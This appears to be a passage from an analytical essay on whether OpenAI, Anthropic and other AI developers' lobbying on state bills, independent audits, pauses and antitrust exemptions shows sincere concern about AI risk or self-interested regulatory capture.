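In 2025 the companies' record mostly supported the sceptic, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different amounts of regulation but neither asked for a limit on the speed of AI development. In March OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In a June *New York Times* essay, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and asked for a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test for dangers. In September Anthropic endorsed California's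 SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead.

They asked for more in 2026. That summer Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all supported independent tests of powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release at once. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, with reviews that would be voluntary at first and might become compulsory. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and could withhold access to frontier models. These proposals would have restrained releases more than development.

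A Massachusetts bill then tested the companies on a more specific proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to set the country's strictest state safeguards for AI. According to a Chinese summary, 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire independent experts every 120 days to assess whether their models could cause catastrophic harm, and publish the results. The state could fine them up to $3 million for violations but could not use a bad result to halt development.

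Anthropic supported the state AI safety bill. OpenAI wanted a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, which mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI warned that reviews every 120 days would delay the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI.

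Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote his state's law on frontier AI, accused technology companies of a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states. According to Axios, OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that the company did not have such a policy yet.

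The charge is partly right. OpenAI sought weaker oversight than a proposed bill would have imposed, citing concerns about delay, weeks before its chief executive endorsed a slower pace. But it accepted a yearly audit, and a company can want frontier development to slow without wanting defensive tools delayed. In mid-September OpenAI endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement followed Coxon's resignation and a week of public alarm, so it may have owed as much to political pressure as to conviction.

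Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president, Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and this one chose Bores as its first target in 2025. Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the memo he later signed, because overriding the states before Congress has passed anything would leave developers with fewer binding rules. But someone who wants one national rule could still want a strict one, and the money is Brockman's own, not OpenAI's.

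| Measure | Effect on speed | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | None directly, but would remove state limits | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked for protection from state laws |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | None | Supported | Asked to comply through other rules |
| Massachusetts reviews, 2026 | Might delay some releases | Supported | Preferred yearly audits |
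| Shared limits on development, November 2026 | Direct | Proposed | Proposed |

The proposals in the last row are the kind of lobbying the sceptic had looked for and not found. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and Brockman wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Amodei also rejects a halt but wants an extra year or two, which closely matches the forum participant's forecast. The proposals are evidence that both companies want some collective restraint, and they would be stronger evidence if the companies spent their lobbying budgets on them.

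### The regulatory-capture reading

A company that wanted protection from competitors would also ask for rules that bind everyone. George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company that supports a law therefore passes the forum's test whether it fears AI or competition from start-ups.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, applies this idea to Anthropic in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that only rich companies can afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules, and that restrictions on open models would push businesses towards paying Anthropic for access. Sacks made a similar complaint about the November essay, calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The arithmetic supports them, since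 a yearly bill of $10 million for evaluators is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $100 million, but 0.1 percent for one that earns $10 billion.

How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. The Massachusetts bill would cost Miller's start-up nothing, because of the $500 million threshold. Rules on open models are more likely to help the leading developers, because such rules could remove cheap competitors, including Chinese ones, from the market. But safety advocates have a separate reason to worry about open models, which is that anyone can remove their safeguards.

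Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. A more telling test would be whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than its competitors. The November proposals do badly on this test. Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning the race, proposed a waiting period between models, which would slow everyone equally and keep the leader in front. OpenAI proposed capability thresholds, which would stop the leader first and let others catch up. The two companies are close enough that the match between each proposal and its proposer's interests may be a coincidence, and Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block a release, which could hurt a leader badly.

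A rule can also attract both sincere and self-interested support. Bruce Yandle (1983), an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they wanted less drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they wanted less competition. Gavin Baker, a technology investor whom Olson quotes, thinks Amodei was surely sincere in September and also that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Someone with a commercial motive may therefore still be afraid, but their support for the rule can't be used as evidence of fear. An observer must look for acts that the motive would not explain.

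### Offers, pauses, shares and exemptions

A developer that offers to slow down only if others do can risk very little. Its expected loss is what it would lose by slowing down multiplied by the chance that the others accept. If it would lose 100 and the chance of acceptance is 2 percent, the expected loss is 2, and a developer with no fear of AI might make the offer to gain goodwill worth 5. If the chance were 50 percent, the expected loss would be 50. Anthropic's June offer depended on developers in several countries stopping under checks that did not yet exist, so its expected loss was near the low end. The offer would have been more convincing if it had required fewer partners and stated the size of the slowdown and a date.

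In September, Bores and the other sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier developers to negotiate such terms immediately, as a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent verification. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. By early December no group of developers had announced such a framework. This is weaker evidence about their beliefs than refusing a lawful and verified pause would be, because state legislators can't waive federal antitrust law or supply the missing inspectors. If developers with the table's three beliefs would ignore the request 95, 85 and 90 percent of the time, their silence raises the probability of "low risk" only from 40 to 42 percent.

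A company that slows down alone gives up more and does nothing to hold back competitors, so capture explains this choice least well. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) Six weeks is about a third of the four months that a company loses in Gan's model by halving its research share. With this delay, Anthropic partly met Sacks's dare, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start on time, or whether it was trying to keep anxious staff from leaving. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of fear for humanity, since any well-run company would stop work to repair a containment failure.

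A pause can also win political goodwill. Berkowitz suggested in September that putting safety before growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A developer that feared political restrictions more than superintelligence might therefore slow down a little.

Admitting evaluators is a credible signal only if they can embarrass the company that admits them. Karpf doubts that they can. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Olson reports that sceptics also object to METR's personal and financial ties to Anthropic. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic for its redactions and for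 how it described its own acceleration, which so far counts against the comparison with Arthur Andersen.

The companies' stock-market plans are weak evidence either way about whether they believe their own warnings. According to Olson, Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion, and he likened the mixture of dire warnings and fundraising to Oppenheimer meeting stock analysts. But a developer that thinks itself the safest contender needs money to stay ahead, just as an unworried one does. Warnings in a prospectus are also inconclusive. Investors can sue over false statements there, which makes a warning riskier than in an essay, but they can also sue over omitted risks, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026 fits its stated concern for safety, but it also fits the caution of a company that had been losing ground to Anthropic and could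 raise money elsewhere.

Requests for exemptions from antitrust law look the most like bargaining. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), Sacks said that companies have a basic obligation to make their products safe and should not demand protection from antitrust law or liability in exchange. The scope of a request is a useful clue to its motive, because a developer that wants a joint slowdown needs permission for little else, while one that wants a cartel would prefer wide permission and no oversight. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver and opposed any weakening of liability, which fits a sincere wish to slow down better than a wish for a cartel. The companies later asked Congress for a broad exemption, which fits sincerity less well. Sacks also told Bloomberg that he could accept audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, so he and Amodei disagree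 less about inspection than the dare suggests.

### What cooperation would fail to prove

Joining a pause would be some evidence that a developer's warnings were sincere, but that evidence could be weak if the developer was in the lead. In the Bayesian example, accepting the pause lowers the probability that a developer thinks the risk is low from 40 percent to 16 percent. That calculation assumes that only one in five unworried developers would accept. The proportion could be much higher among leading companies, because a pause might freeze their advantage, as Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have both warned. If three in five unworried leaders would accept, the probability falls only to 36 percent.

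Concern for profit can also be enough to make developers coordinate. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down together without caring about anyone else, because a disaster would end their earnings. Those firms believe in the danger, but a developer that doesn't might still join a pause if it was short of chips, losing the race or expecting harsher laws.

Some forms of cooperation require little fear of AI. On 14 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took a call on stage from President Trump, who attacked the push for a slowdown as political. Huang then played down the risks of AI, 凤凰网 reported. Fifteen days later he signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside Amodei. An observer could infer very little about either man's beliefs from the signatures alone.

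Proof that the developers are sincere would not show that they are right. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), an essay on AI insiders' warnings that September, Karpf granted that the warnings were more than marketing hype but said the insiders' belief was no reason for anyone else to share it. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a companion page to a book that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, accepts the danger but also separates executives' motives from the question of whether the danger is real. It says that chief executives might exploit talk of danger to promote their products, and that the products might be dangerous anyway.
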